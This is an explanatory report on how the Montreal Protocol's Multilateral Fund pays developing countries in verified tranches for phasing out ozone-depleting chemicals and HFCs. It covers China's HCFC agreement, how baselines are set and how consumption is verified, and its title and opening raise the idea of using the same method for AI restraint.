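# Paying for verified phase-out in tranches: the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and its use for AI restraint

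## The ozone fund and why it began to pay in tranches

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to stop making and consuming chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which filters out harmful ultraviolet light. Its 198 parties include every country. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Since about 2000 the Fund has mostly paid in instalments, called tranches. A government promises a national limit for each year, the country's figures are independently checked against that limit, and the Fund pays the next tranche if the country kept its promise. Governments might use the same method to pay one another for verified limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI), though chemicals are in several ways the easier case.

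### What the Protocol limits

The first chemicals on the list were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and halons, which put out fires. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) came next. Industry had adopted many of them as substitutes for CFCs, but they also destroy ozone, though much less per tonne. Their substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. The parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, and 176 parties had ratified it by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

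Article 5 of the treaty sets later deadlines for developing countries that consumed no more than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, according to Kelly's (2004) evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*. These "Article 5 countries" had contributed little to the damage, and the parties thought it fair to give them more time. Developed countries had given up virtually all their CFCs by 1996, according to CSRwire's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%*. Article 5 countries had no limit until July 1999, when each had to freeze its consumption at its 1995–1997 average. They then had to halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

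The remaining deadlines concern the two later families, HCFCs and HFCs. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the treaty's expert advisory body, lists them in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). Article 5 countries must cut HCFCs to 97.5% below their baseline by 1 January 2030, and may use the remainder until 2040, mainly to service old equipment. Most Article 5 countries must cut HFCs to 10% below baseline by 2029, while ten others, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, need only freeze consumption by 2028.

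"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports. Production excludes anything the country destroyed by an approved method or its factories used up as raw material for other chemicals. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, turns 100 into other chemicals, imports 300 and exports 400. Its consumption is 900 + 300 − 400 = 800 tonnes. The figure is the same whether those 800 tonnes went into refrigerators, leaked into the air or are still in a warehouse.

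This definition is convenient for a government with few inspectors, because a few chemical plants and the customs service can supply nearly all the figures it needs, whereas nobody could measure the leaks from millions of refrigerators. However, the calculation misses chemicals that are made in secret factories or smuggled.

Some of these chemicals also do far more damage than others, so the parties multiply the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), its expected effect on the ozone layer relative to the same mass of CFC-11. HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, has an ODP of 0.055, so 800 tonnes of it count as 44 ODP tonnes. A country can switch between chemicals in the same group as long as the weighted total stays under its limit. HFCs have an ODP of zero, so the parties measure them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent instead.

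### Who pays, who decides and who does the work

The original treaty had no way of paying anyone. Kelly traces the Fund to developing countries' dissatisfaction with this. They had some leverage because only 21 of them had ratified the treaty when the Fund's secretariat opened in Montreal in January 1991. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, so governments that stayed out risked losing their suppliers. Once the Fund existed, governments that joined could have their costs covered.

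Developed countries contribute to the Fund in three-year rounds called replenishments, and the annual Meeting of the Parties sets the size of each. An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides which plans and projects get the money. Its members have equal votes but work by consensus, and as of 2005 they had never voted. The rest of the regime also avoids votes. When the parties disagreed about the membership of a different committee in 2026, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) reported that a vote would have been the first in the Protocol's history, and they avoided it. Because the Executive Committee works by consensus, donors and recipients can each hold up a payment or a penalty.

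The Committee contracts with four implementing agencies to carry out projects: the World Bank and the United Nations bodies for development (UNDP), the environment (UNEP) and industrial development (UNIDO). In July 2026 it added the World Meteorological Organization for three pilot projects that will measure controlled gases in the air, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Each donor may also spend up to a fifth of its contribution directly on work with a recipient country. The Fund's secretariat reviews every proposal before the Committee sees it, and it has no stake in large budgets because it carries out no projects itself. By the end of 2004, the agencies had asked for $3.21 billion for work that the Committee approved at $1.97 billion.

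Each recipient country has a national ozone unit, sometimes a single official whose salary the Fund pays. The unit manages the country's phase-out programme and collects the yearly production and trade figures, which go to the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat is the treaty's office and is separate from the Fund's.

When a country exceeds its treaty limit, an Implementation Committee reviews the case and recommends a response to the parties, usually a plan for returning to compliance. This happens regardless of what the Fund does about the country's money. Harsher measures are very rare. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records as the first suspension of its kind.

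### One factory at a time

In the 1990s the Fund paid for projects one at a time. For example, a refrigerator maker might use one CFC to blow its insulating foam and another as the coolant. An implementing agency would work out what the firm needed to stop using them, and the Fund would cover the "incremental cost", the expense the firm would not have had without the treaty. The firm then installed the new equipment and gave up the old, and the agency reported how many ODP tonnes the project had eliminated. The Committee favoured projects that eliminated the most ODP tonnes per dollar.

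As Article 5 countries had no limits to meet before 1999, the Fund's aim in those years was to slow growth. The growth did slow. Developing countries consumed about 188,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986. On the trend of the time they would have reached about 570,000 by 1999, and their actual baseline was about 212,000. (A projection that lets growth run on unchecked for 13 years flatters any programme, and how much of the gap the Fund caused is a question of its own.)

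Each project bound only a firm, while the treaty was about to bind the whole country. In a hypothetical case, a country consumes 1,000 ODP tonnes a year, and the Fund pays to convert factories that account for 200. Every project succeeds, but the remaining firms, which use 800 tonnes, grow by 8% a year and use 1,008 after three years. The Fund has paid in full for 200 tonnes of reductions, and the country consumes more than it did at the start. Importers could also sell the CFCs that the converted factories gave up to other customers. No project agreement stopped a new workshop from opening and using them, and that workshop might then request funding too.

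The agencies delivered the converted factories they had promised, so no one had breached a contract. But once the freeze took effect in July 1999, a government could host many successful projects and still miss its limit.

### From projects to national agreements

The Executive Committee changed the terms in 2001, in decisions 34/66 and 35/57. (The first number is the meeting number; the Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Fourteenth Meeting of the Parties* dates the 35th meeting to 5–7 December 2001.) A country that wanted further money now had to commit to lasting reductions in its total national consumption. It also received a starting point for that consumption, from which the Committee would subtract every tonne whose phase-out it funded. If the country in the example has a starting point of 1,000 tonnes and the Fund has paid to phase out 200, then 800 remain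 eligible for support. The government must deal with any growth beyond that without the Fund's money.

A contract called the multi-year agreement puts this into practice. The government accepts a consumption limit for each year that is at least as strict as the treaty's. The Committee agrees in principle to a total sum and a schedule of tranches. Before the Committee releases a tranche, an independent verifier has to confirm that the country stayed within its limits. If it did not, the Committee can reduce or suspend the funding. In return, the government gets some freedom to move money within its plan, for example from converting a factory to training repair technicians.

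Under an agreement, donors can no longer trace each dollar to a piece of equipment, and the government takes on the risk that national consumption will grow anyway, which nobody in particular carried before. Only the government has much power to reduce that risk, because it can license imports, set quotas and ban new CFC equipment. An agreement also reaches users whom single projects could hardly reach, such as small repair shops that buy refrigerant by the cylinder.

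The Committee had tried the approach on production before 2001, notably in an agreement to close China's CFC plants. The approach then spread quickly to national consumption. By June 2005 the Committee had concluded 71 agreements with 47 countries, covering 295,834 ODP tonnes.

The CFC plans ended with the 2010 deadline, and the Fund then used the same structure for HCFCs, the next family of chemicals. An HCFC phase-out management plan (HPMP) usually comes in stages, each with its own agreement and tranches. Argentina, for example, obtained approval in 2025 for a third stage that is to end its HCFC consumption by 2030. Most Article 5 countries have now submitted their last stage. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes that under the subtraction rule, a country whose plan covers total phase-out has no eligible tonnes left, so if it later wants to keep the small servicing allowance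 for 2030–2040, the Committee may change its targets but not its funding.

For HFCs the equivalent is the Kigali HFC implementation plan (KIP). By October 2026 the Committee had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries, for a total of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). These plans aim for a "phase-down" because the treaty allows some HFC consumption to continue indefinitely. Several go beyond the treaty's requirements. The Multilateral Fund's review of the year, *2025* (2025), gives the examples of Egypt and Lebanon, which both committed to being 15% below baseline by 2029, when the treaty requires 10%. The accounting took longer to settle. The Committee dealt with the HFC starting point at its 96th meeting in 2025, nine years after the Kigali Amendment, according to *Presentation of the work of the Executive Committee* by Alessandro Guiliano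 Peru (2025), then the Committee's chair.

### The Fund's size, and the cut of November 2026

According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the Fund approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries between 1991 and the end of 2025. That is a small sum for 35 years of global industrial change. In 2025 the Committee approved 286 projects worth $138.2 million at its two meetings, the 96th and 97th, with $57.8 million going to HCFC work and $52.6 million to HFCs. At its 98th meeting, in July 2026, it approved $111.3 million for 149 projects and activities in 93 countries. It also agreed to two projects of a new type, together worth $44.2 million, in which borrowers repay the money and the Fund's partners lend it out again for efficient cooling equipment.

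In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali to settle the budget for 2027–2029. The Panel had first estimated the need at $1.282–1.755 billion. During the talks, allAfrica reported the Panel's later estimate of $1.230–1.692 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the low end of that range. According to the Ozone Secretariat, only $360 million of that is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier rounds.

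| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, with interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 455.0 | 55.0 | 510.0 |
| 2003–2005 | 474.0 | 99.0 | 573.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 400.0 | 50.0 | 450.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 360.0 | 335.0 | 695.0 |

The new total is the Fund's second largest, not adjusted for inflation, but the new contributions are the smallest since the $240 million it opened with in 1991–1993. The parties were arguing, roughly, about which of those facts matters more.

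Donors had made their case at a preparatory meeting in July. Australia and the United States argued that the last round had far exceeded what recipients needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates lead to a large rollover of funds. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the Panel to start from what countries actually consume. As instructed, the Panel had measured the required cuts from each country's baseline, which overstates the work wherever consumption is already lower. It conceded to Japan that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 Article 5 countries then outside the Kigali Amendment would join. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye replied that their needs were growing. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that, after the decision, many delegates objected that the sum did not reflect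 the real needs of the next three years.

The slow pace of spending gives some support to the donors' case for a smaller budget. Spending the $965 million budget for 2024–2026 evenly would have meant about $320 million a year, and the projects approved in 2025 came to less than half of that. But slow approvals are weak evidence of low need, because the Committee was still settling the cost rules and starting points for HFCs. The work it put off will need funding in the years that the smaller budget has to cover.

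The size of the fund's budget affects whether it can make the payments in a multi-year agreement. Lebanon's plan, for example, sets a target of 40% below baseline for 2032, but the parties have so far agreed on funding only up to 2029. Any tranche due after that depends on contributions that no donor has yet pledged.

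## Setting the limits and the payment schedule

Every multi-year agreement has a table with a consumption limit and a payment for each year. The Fund's leverage over a government depends largely on how the payments are matched to the limits, and they can be matched badly. The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, from 2012, covers stage I of China's HCFC phase-out, with payments from 2011 to 2015. It is a good example because the sums are large and the table is detailed.

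### China's starting point and limits

Appendix 1-A of the agreement lists China's starting point, 18,865.4 ODP tonnes, which determines how many tonnes the Fund will pay to remove. Nearly all of it is HCFC-22 (11,495.3 tonnes), HCFC-141b (5,885.2) and HCFC-142b (1,470.5). The starting point is about 2% below China's treaty baseline of 19,269.0 tonnes, which is the country's average consumption in 2009 and 2010 and determines how much the treaty lets it consume.

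The limits are in Appendix 2-A. China could consume 18,865.4 tonnes in both 2013 and 2014, and 16,978.9 in 2015, a 10% cut. It had no limit in 2011 or 2012 because the treaty's freeze on HCFCs in developing countries began in 2013.

China also accepted limits for five manufacturing sectors. Makers of rigid polyurethane foam had to cut by 17% between 2014 and 2015, solvent users by 8%, and the other three sectors by 10%. These cuts made up the whole national reduction. The remaining 3,928 tonnes or so of the national total, which included the refrigerant that repair shops use, had no separate limit and did not have to fall. The penalty rate applied only to the national total, though the Committee could treat a sector's overshoot as a breach of the agreement.

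In the table, the national limit falls by 1,886.5 tonnes, but the Fund agreed to pay for the removal of 3,385.8 tonnes. The likely reason is that China's consumption grew. Nothing capped it until 2013, and by then it had probably risen above the 2009–2010 average, so China had to undo that growth before it could cut 10% from the starting point. At $270 million in total, the Fund was paying about $80 for each ODP kilogram removed.

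### When the money was due

The Committee was to consider each tranche at its last meeting of the year. Nobody can verify a year's consumption before the year is over, so the latest verified figures at that meeting were for the previous year. Matching each payment to the previous year's limit gives the following schedule.

| Tranche due at the end of | Amount ($ million) | Share of the total, cumulative | Latest year with a limit that the Committee could check | Unpaid balance afterwards ($ million) |
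|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 127.0 | 47% | None | 143.0 |
| 2012 | 32.9 | 59% | None | 110.1 |
| 2013 | 37.8 | 73% | None | 72.3 |
| 2014 | 32.4 | 85% | 2013 | 39.9 |
| 2015 | 39.9 | 100% | 2014 | 0 |

59% of the money was due before the first year with a limit began, and 73% before the Committee could check compliance with any limit. The last two tranches, worth $72.3 million, depended on China having kept its consumption within the freeze. No payment depended on the 10% cut, because the figures for 2015 would arrive in 2016, when the Fund had nothing left to withhold under this agreement.

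The earlier tranches did have other conditions. China had to report significant progress, use more than 20% of the previous tranche and, from December 2012, confirm that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas. But a government can meet all these conditions while national consumption is still rising.

These were planned dates, and the first commitment did come early. In July 2011, almost a year and a half before the first limit took effect, the Committee agreed to $265 million for the stage, according to the environmental institute IISD (2011). The remaining $5 million equals the budget of the solvent plan. A delay to a later tranche would strengthen the check, because China had to have met the limit in every year for which it already owed data. If the final tranche had slipped from late 2015 to late 2016, it would have depended on the 10% cut. Delays are common enough that the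 Committee has a rule for countries that request two or more tranches at one meeting. It considers these requests case by case (UNEP, 2016).

### Why pay early?

The main reason for paying early is that conversion costs come first. A firm that makes air conditioners has to buy and install new equipment and train its staff before it can give up HCFC-22. Few firms will do that on the promise of a payment four years later, and the few that will would need to borrow. China's table fits this explanation. The manufacturing plans were to receive between 42% and 53% of their money in the first tranche, while the plan for repair shops, where most of the work is years of training, was to receive 29%.

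Early money can also make a promise easier to keep. Under the agreement, China promised to convert at least 18 production lines for room air conditioners to hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer. Once a factory has rebuilt a line for hydrocarbons, going back to HCFC-22 would cost it money, so there is less need for a threat to withhold payment to keep that factory from switching back. The conversion does not stop a new competitor from using HCFC-22.

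Recipients also have to worry about whether the Fund will pay, since donors pledge money only three years at a time. China's agreement protects it from later changes to the Committee's cost rules, but no clause can make donors contribute. After the budget decision of November 2026, a government offered most of its money in 2031 might reasonably ask for more of it in 2028.

Paying late helps preserve a government's financial reason to comply. Suppose it would gain G by exceeding its limit in some year, but would lose an unpaid balance B and put at risk any later agreements, worth V. It has a financial reason to comply only if B + V is greater than G, though it may have other reasons, such as its treaty obligations. Front-loading shrinks B just as the limits start to tighten. By the time China's 10% cut took effect, B was down to $39.9 million, which at the stage's average price would pay to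 remove about 500 tonnes, just over a quarter of the cut.

Some costs arise only after the new production line is running, and the Fund could pay those later without leaving any factory short of capital. The Fund covers these "incremental operating costs", such as the higher price of a substitute chemical during the first period of production, as well as the one-off cost of equipment. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) sets out the new cost rules for HFCs. The Fund will normally pay up to $13.60 per kilogram to convert a maker of home air conditioners, of which up to $7.60 can be for operating costs. For commercial refrigeration the figures are $16.50 and $5.50. So between a third and somewhat over half of the maximum grant can go to operating costs. Holding that part back until a verifier has confirmed that the country met its national limit seems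 a fair compromise, although the firm would then carry the risk that other firms push the country over the limit.

### What stage II restored

China met its 2015 limit, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018). The prospect of a second agreement may have helped. According to the Chinese appliance makers' association CHEAA, the Committee discussed the stage II plan for room air conditioners in May 2016 and was expected to approve it at the next meeting. By then China's 2015 figures would have been available. The Committee could therefore check the result of the 10% cut before committing new money, even though it had already committed all the money under the first agreement.

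A lot of money was at stake in that decision. After stage I, China still had 15,420 tonnes for which it could seek funding. At the stage I price of $80 per kilogram, that funding would have come to about $1.2 billion, or 30 times the last tranche. This estimate is rough because the price differs between sectors and the parties negotiate it each time, but it suggests that V was far larger than B. The Committee's habit of deciding by consensus also helped the donors, because a single member could hold up a new agreement, whereas recovering money the Committee had already approved would have needed everyone's consent.

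The agreement also gave China a reason to keep to the limit. China could never claim funding for consumption above the 2015 level, so if it had let consumption rise past 16,978.9 tonnes, it would have had to remove the excess at its own expense.

So stage II restored much of the leverage that the stage I schedule had given away, but a country in its last stage has no further HCFC money to expect. Most Article 5 countries have now reached that point. They may still want money for HFCs, and a donor could be slow to approve an HFC tranche for a country that had broken its HCFC limits. But that threat depends on diplomacy and is much vaguer than the threat of withholding an unpaid balance.

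### Holding back a share for the last year

In decision 62/17, the Committee asked the agencies to hold back at least 10% of refrigeration servicing funds for the last tranche, and to schedule that tranche for the last year of the plan. It applied the same minimum to later stages.

How much protection this rule gives depends on the country. In a small country with no factories using HCFCs, servicing may be the entire plan, so the rule holds back 10% of all the funding. China's stage I agreement allotted $5.64 million of its $270 million to servicing, so the rule required holding back only $564,000, or 0.2% of the total. China's last tranche was far larger than that, but the weakness was its timing.

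The rule does not fix the date either. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2026) assumed in its budget estimates that countries would receive their last HCFC tranche in 2030. The 97.5% cut first applies that year, but nobody can verify 2030 consumption until 2031. A tranche paid in 2030 can therefore depend only on consumption up to 2029, when the treaty still allows a country almost a third of its baseline. The last tranche needs to arrive a year later, which should not be hard to arrange because an agreement normally stays open for a year after its last limit. China's agreement ran until the end of 2016, so it could have included a final tranche late that year.

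HFC agreements may or may not hold back money until the cuts are verified. In December 2024 the Committee settled most of the standard text for these agreements, but not Appendices 1-A and 2-A, which contain the starting point, the limits and the payments. To estimate a budget, TEAP used two payment patterns for countries that do not yet have a plan and must cut by 10% from 1 January 2029. In the faster pattern, the Fund would pay all of the stage I money in 2027–2029, before anyone could verify the first year of the cut. In the slower one, 10% of the money would remain for 2030–2032. These patterns do not bind the Committee, but the slower one is clearly better for enforcement.

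### Paying for each tonne once

The last rows of China's table show how much of its consumption of each chemical is still eligible for funding, which the Fund calls the "remaining eligible consumption". For HCFC-141b, China started with 5,885.18 tonnes. Earlier projects funded the phase-out of 16.71 tonnes and stage I funded another 1,681.29, which left 4,187.18.

Suppose the Fund pays a foam maker to give up 100 tonnes of HCFC-141b, and a new firm then opens and starts using 100 tonnes. If the government asks for help with the new firm, that grant uses up some of the country's remaining eligible tonnes. The government will then run out of eligible tonnes while firms are still using the chemical, and it has to pay for the difference itself. China accepted such a difference in stage I, when its limit for 2015 was 16,978.9 tonnes but only 15,420 were still eligible for funding.

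The Committee has applied this method to HFCs, with some additions. In most countries, factory capacity installed after 1 January 2020 is ineligible for funding, so firms have no reason to build a line in order to be paid for converting it. Another rule covers polyols, foam chemicals that suppliers often sell with the HFC already mixed in. The country that mixes them has counted the HFC as its own consumption, and the country that imports the mixture may want funding to stop using it. To avoid paying both for the same kilogram, the Committee subtracts the exported HFC from the mixing country's starting point.

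The account prevents two payments for the same tonne, though a factory can still receive more than one grant. A firm that used the Fund's money to replace CFCs with HFCs can now get another grant to replace the HFCs. The Committee will also pay a firm again if it moved to a milder HFC because nothing better was available, provided the country needs a further conversion to reach its final target. This seems fair to firms that did what the Fund asked at the time, but it means donors pay twice when a substitute is badly chosen.

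### Baselines that are too high

This bookkeeping works only if the initial figures are right. If a country's starting point is 1,000 tonnes too high, it can be paid for 1,000 tonnes of reductions it never has to make. If its baseline is too high, it can meet its limits without making any cuts.

The best-known example comes from a climate scheme, the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to richer countries. Some of the most lucrative projects were at factories making HCFC-22, which produce the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23 as waste. Each tonne of HFC-23 they destroyed earned 11,700 credits, and destroying it was cheap. The baseline was the amount of HFC-23 the factory would otherwise have released, which it could influence through how it ran the process. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*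 (Schneider 2011) found that the factories generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it, and that the crediting rules seemed to determine how much HCFC-22 they made. Buyers were therefore probably paying, in part, to destroy HFC-23 that the factories would not have generated without the credits.

The Fund is less exposed to this because it fixes the starting point once. A country that consumes more after its baseline years gets no extra money for it. The Fund is still exposed during the baseline years, since governments know in advance which years will count. When the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, they chose 2020–2022 for most developing countries and 2024–2026 for the rest. Importers who expect quotas also have their own reasons to stock up.

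A steep rise in consumption during the baseline years is hard to interpret. The United Arab Emirates, whose baseline years are 2024–2026, reported HFC consumption of 149 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2024, over 20% more than India and Brazil combined, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2026), a campaign group. A high baseline would give the Emirates looser limits, but they do not ask the Fund for money, so they cannot be inflating their figures to get a larger grant. Countries also ask to correct past data in both directions, with Belize seeking to lower its baseline by two-thirds and Somalia seeking to raise its own.

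The larger problem with HFC baselines is an allowance that the parties negotiated openly. For most developing countries, the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65% of the country's HCFC baseline. UNEP explains that the parties added the HCFC part because firms giving up HCFCs would switch to HFCs in some uses. The allowance turned out to be generous. EIA (2025) calculated that these countries' HCFC consumption averaged only 41% of their HCFC baseline in 2020–2022. That figure is shaky, because the countries in the data for 2021 and 2022 represent less than half of the HCFC baseline covered in 2020, but the figure for 2020 alone is 49%, which is still well below 65%.

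As a result, a limit below the baseline can still allow a country's consumption to rise. EIA found that 69 of the 84 HFC plans approved by June 2026 set limits for 2029 above the country's average consumption in 2020–2022. The plans below, which governments submitted in 2025 and 2026, show how much the HCFC allowance matters.

| Country | HCFC part of the baseline | 2029 limit compared with the baseline | Compared with average consumption in 2020–2022 | Compared with consumption in 2024 |
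|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 60% | −15% | +114% | −15% |
| Brazil | 27% | −10% | +23% | +50% |
| Thailand | 27% | −20% | +10% | +45% |
| Uganda | 8% | −10% | −2% | −1% |
| Guinea-Bissau | 8% | −17% | −10% | +5% |

Thailand's plan is more ambitious than the treaty requires, but the country could still increase its consumption by 45% from the 2024 level without losing a tranche. Both Thailand and Brazil consumed less in 2024 than the treaty will allow them in 2035, after the 30% cut. If their consumption stayed at that level, no treaty limit would bind either country until the 50% cut in 2040. Until then, verifying that they had met their national limits would reveal little about whether the Fund's money had achieved anything.

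Botswana, by contrast, more than doubled its consumption between the baseline years and 2024, so it used nearly all of the room the formula gave it and now has a real cut to make. Demand for cooling is growing in most of these countries. EIA accepts that some growth was appropriate, but objects to a formula that gives a similar allowance to countries whose consumption is falling.

The Committee has a partial remedy for small countries. Those that use up to 360 tonnes of HFCs a year for servicing receive a fixed sum of $135,000 to $360,000, depending on their size, for meeting the 10% target. They get 20% more if they commit to a 10% cut from what they actually consumed in the baseline years. Guinea-Bissau's plan includes a cut of that size.

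For larger countries, much depends on the starting point, which the Committee decided in December 2024 to measure in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In May 2025 it agreed on a method for estimating the maximum HFC consumption eligible for funding, according to the Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting executive committee concludes successfully*. Most HFC plans now in force are older than that method. As of August 2025, the Committee had not settled how to calculate what larger countries should subtract for reductions in servicing. Small countries that use HFCs only for servicing have no starting point for now, and the Committee plans to revisit the level of the starting point at its last meeting of 2029.

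## Verifying that a limit was met

In a small country, one consultant often does the independent check before a tranche, spending a few months comparing import records from different offices. In China, verifiers also had to check the output of chemical plants and a sample of converted production lines. In both cases, most of the evidence comes from the government or from companies it regulates, which limits what a verifier can find.

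### Licences and quotas

Most Article 5 countries make no HCFCs, so their consumption is imports minus exports. The government divides the year's limit among importers as quotas, and importers need a licence to bring the chemicals in. Customs officers check each shipment against the licence and record it. In Iran, for example, the national ozone unit runs the quotas with the trade ministry and customs, according to UNDP.

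The parties agreed on a licensing system for trade in 1997, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 July 2012* (2012). They later extended the licensing requirement to HFCs, and by late 2025 four parties had not yet reported having such a system, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). Licensing helps prevent illegal imports and leaves several sets of records that a verifier can compare. The invented figures below are for a country with a limit of 100 tonnes.

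| Importer | Quota (tonnes) | Licensed (tonnes) | Recorded by customs (tonnes) | Reported by the importer (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 44 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 19 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 91 | 90 |

The country is under its limit on every measure, and the customs and importer totals differ by only one tonne. But a verifier who compared only the totals would miss two errors that nearly cancel out. Importer A reported what its licence allowed instead of what it imported, and customs recorded 7 tonnes from importer C that no licence covers. C may have smuggled them, or a customs officer may have entered some other refrigerant under the wrong code.

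For this reason, UNEP asked for a table by year and importer when it advertised for a verifier in 2026 (*Consultant for conducting Verification of HCFC Consumption in Timor Leste*). It said one problem the consultant might find was that licensed amounts had been reported instead of actual imports.

### One verification, step by step

The Multilateral Fund has separate guidelines for verifying HCFC consumption and production, both listed in its *Project guides tools*. An implementing agency hires someone to do the verification. UNDP's *Individual Consultants Procurement Notice* (2021) describes the job for Moldova. The Committee had approved $30,000 for the verification, and UNDP wanted one national consultant for up to 55 working days between April and June 2021. The consultant had to compare consumption in each year from 2015 to 2020 with the limit in Moldova's agreement.

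The consultant first had to review the rules on who may import HCFCs, which customs codes apply, how the licensing authority and customs keep each other informed, and what officers do with a suspicious shipment. The consultant then had to compare imports and exports with the permits issued, compare the quotas issued with the quotas used, and read a representative sample of importers' reports. If the import data differed from what Moldova had reported under the treaty, the consultant had to explain why.

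For Timor-Leste, UNEP also required the consultant to describe each step of the verification in the final report, investigate and explain any discrepancies, and confirm whether the country had met its target. In the same report, the consultant had to assess whether the licensing and quota system could keep the country within its future limits and whether the government had acted on the previous report's recommendations.

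Physical inspection seems to play a small part in verification. Representatives of the Fund's secretariat, the World Bank and UNEP told the Implementation Committee in 2025 that an expert checking a licensing system typically interviews customs officers, the ozone unit and importers. The Timor-Leste job was home-based, as was a similar one for Bahrain and Kuwait in *Consultancy*, a listing on the job site UNtalent. A home-based consultant may still travel, but UNEP's list of duties for Timor-Leste did not include opening warehouses or weighing cylinders.

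Routine verifications take six to nine months, depending on how hard the records are to cross-check. China had to submit its documents eight weeks before the Committee met, or twelve weeks for a tranche above $5 million. A verifier who starts in January on the previous year's figures would finish between July and October, leaving little time to submit the documents for a December meeting.

### Checking a fifth of the small countries

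The standard agreement lets the Committee waive verification, and the Committee does so in most years for countries with an HCFC baseline of up to 360 tonnes. Each year the Fund's secretariat picks about a fifth of these countries that have an approved plan, and the Committee pays for verification reports on them.

The main reason for sampling is cost. If there were 80 such countries, annual reports at $30,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, while reports on a fifth of them would cost $480,000. Reports are also expensive relative to the grants, since a country that uses very little HFC may receive only $135,000 for its first cut, less than the cost of five annual reports.

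The drawback is delay, because a country can expect a check only about once in five years. Moldova's check covered six years, and the report was due in June 2021, after the last year with a limit in that stage of its plan. If Moldova had exceeded its limit in 2016 and reported a lower figure, an outside check might have come five years later, too late to affect the next payment. The government would still have risked being caught eventually, since the verifier covers the years in between, but by then the Fund may have little left to withhold.

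### China's two checks

China's stage I agreement required one check on national consumption and another on the funded factories. A country can pass one check and fail the other. If every funded factory converts but new competitors open, national consumption may still exceed the limit. If demand for air conditioners falls, the country may meet its limit even though the funded factories have not converted.

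The World Bank had to appoint an independent entity to verify national consumption. Under the Multilateral Fund's agreement, the figure came from production data and government import and export records. China planned to support these with quotas for large users. In sectors with many small firms, such as foam, it would limit how much of each chemical could be sold on the domestic market, since nobody could monitor every workshop.

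The national check is much harder when a country produces the chemicals itself. HCFC-22 that a factory turns into another chemical does not count as consumption, so a plant could hide refrigerant sales by recording them as sales of raw material. To catch this, a verifier has to compare the plant's output with its stocks and sales, and find out what the buyers did with the chemical.

For the factories, the agreement required the verifier to check a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines that finished converting that year. The sample also had to cover at least 10% of the consumption phased out in the sector that year. If 40 foam lines converted and together gave up 500 tonnes, the verifier would have to check at least two lines, accounting for at least 50 tonnes. If the two lines drawn were small and had used only 10 tonnes each, the verifier would have to add more.

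A sample this small will often miss cheating. If 4 of the 40 lines had not converted, a random sample of two would miss all four with probability (36/40) × (35/39), or about 81%. If 10 lines had not converted, the chance of missing them all would still be 56%. Checking four lines instead of two would lower the 81% to 64%. The sample will usually expose a sector where most conversions are fake, but it will often miss a few dishonest firms. It may still deter them, because a firm does not know in advance whether the verifier will choose it. The agency running the sector also supervises the conversions, so the sample is not the only check.

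Factory visits can turn up errors that don't show in the paperwork. In May 2006 UNIDO received a verification report on the CFCs used by Chinese makers of asthma inhalers. Later that month UNIDO staff and Chinese officials visited some of them in Wuxi and Shanghai, and the figures they collected did not match the report. They postponed the sector's funding plan to 2007 to check the consumption figures again, this time with visits to the larger users. This check measured the sector's consumption before the Fund paid to convert it, when an inflated figure could have cost the Fund money.

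Neither check helps much against a plant that keeps its production off the books. UNEP's *Information on illegal trade (production and consumption) reported by parties* says that in June 2020 Chinese authorities found that a maker of HFC-32 in Henan had illegally produced 10.7 tonnes of HCFC-22. Someone in the industry had reported the firm. The authorities destroyed the equipment and fined the firm 1 million yuan. Weighted by its effect on ozone, the illegal output was about 0.6 ODP tonnes, which no verifier would have noticed in the national total, since China's limit in 2015 was almost 17,000.

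### Who chooses the verifier

The agencies that choose the verifiers also run the projects. The World Bank chose the verifier of China's national consumption, after consulting the government, and also led the $73 million plan for polyurethane foam. UNDP was responsible for choosing the verifier of the converted lines, but could delegate that choice to the agency in charge of each sector. UNIDO, for example, was managing the conversion of air-conditioner lines and could have commissioned the check on them.

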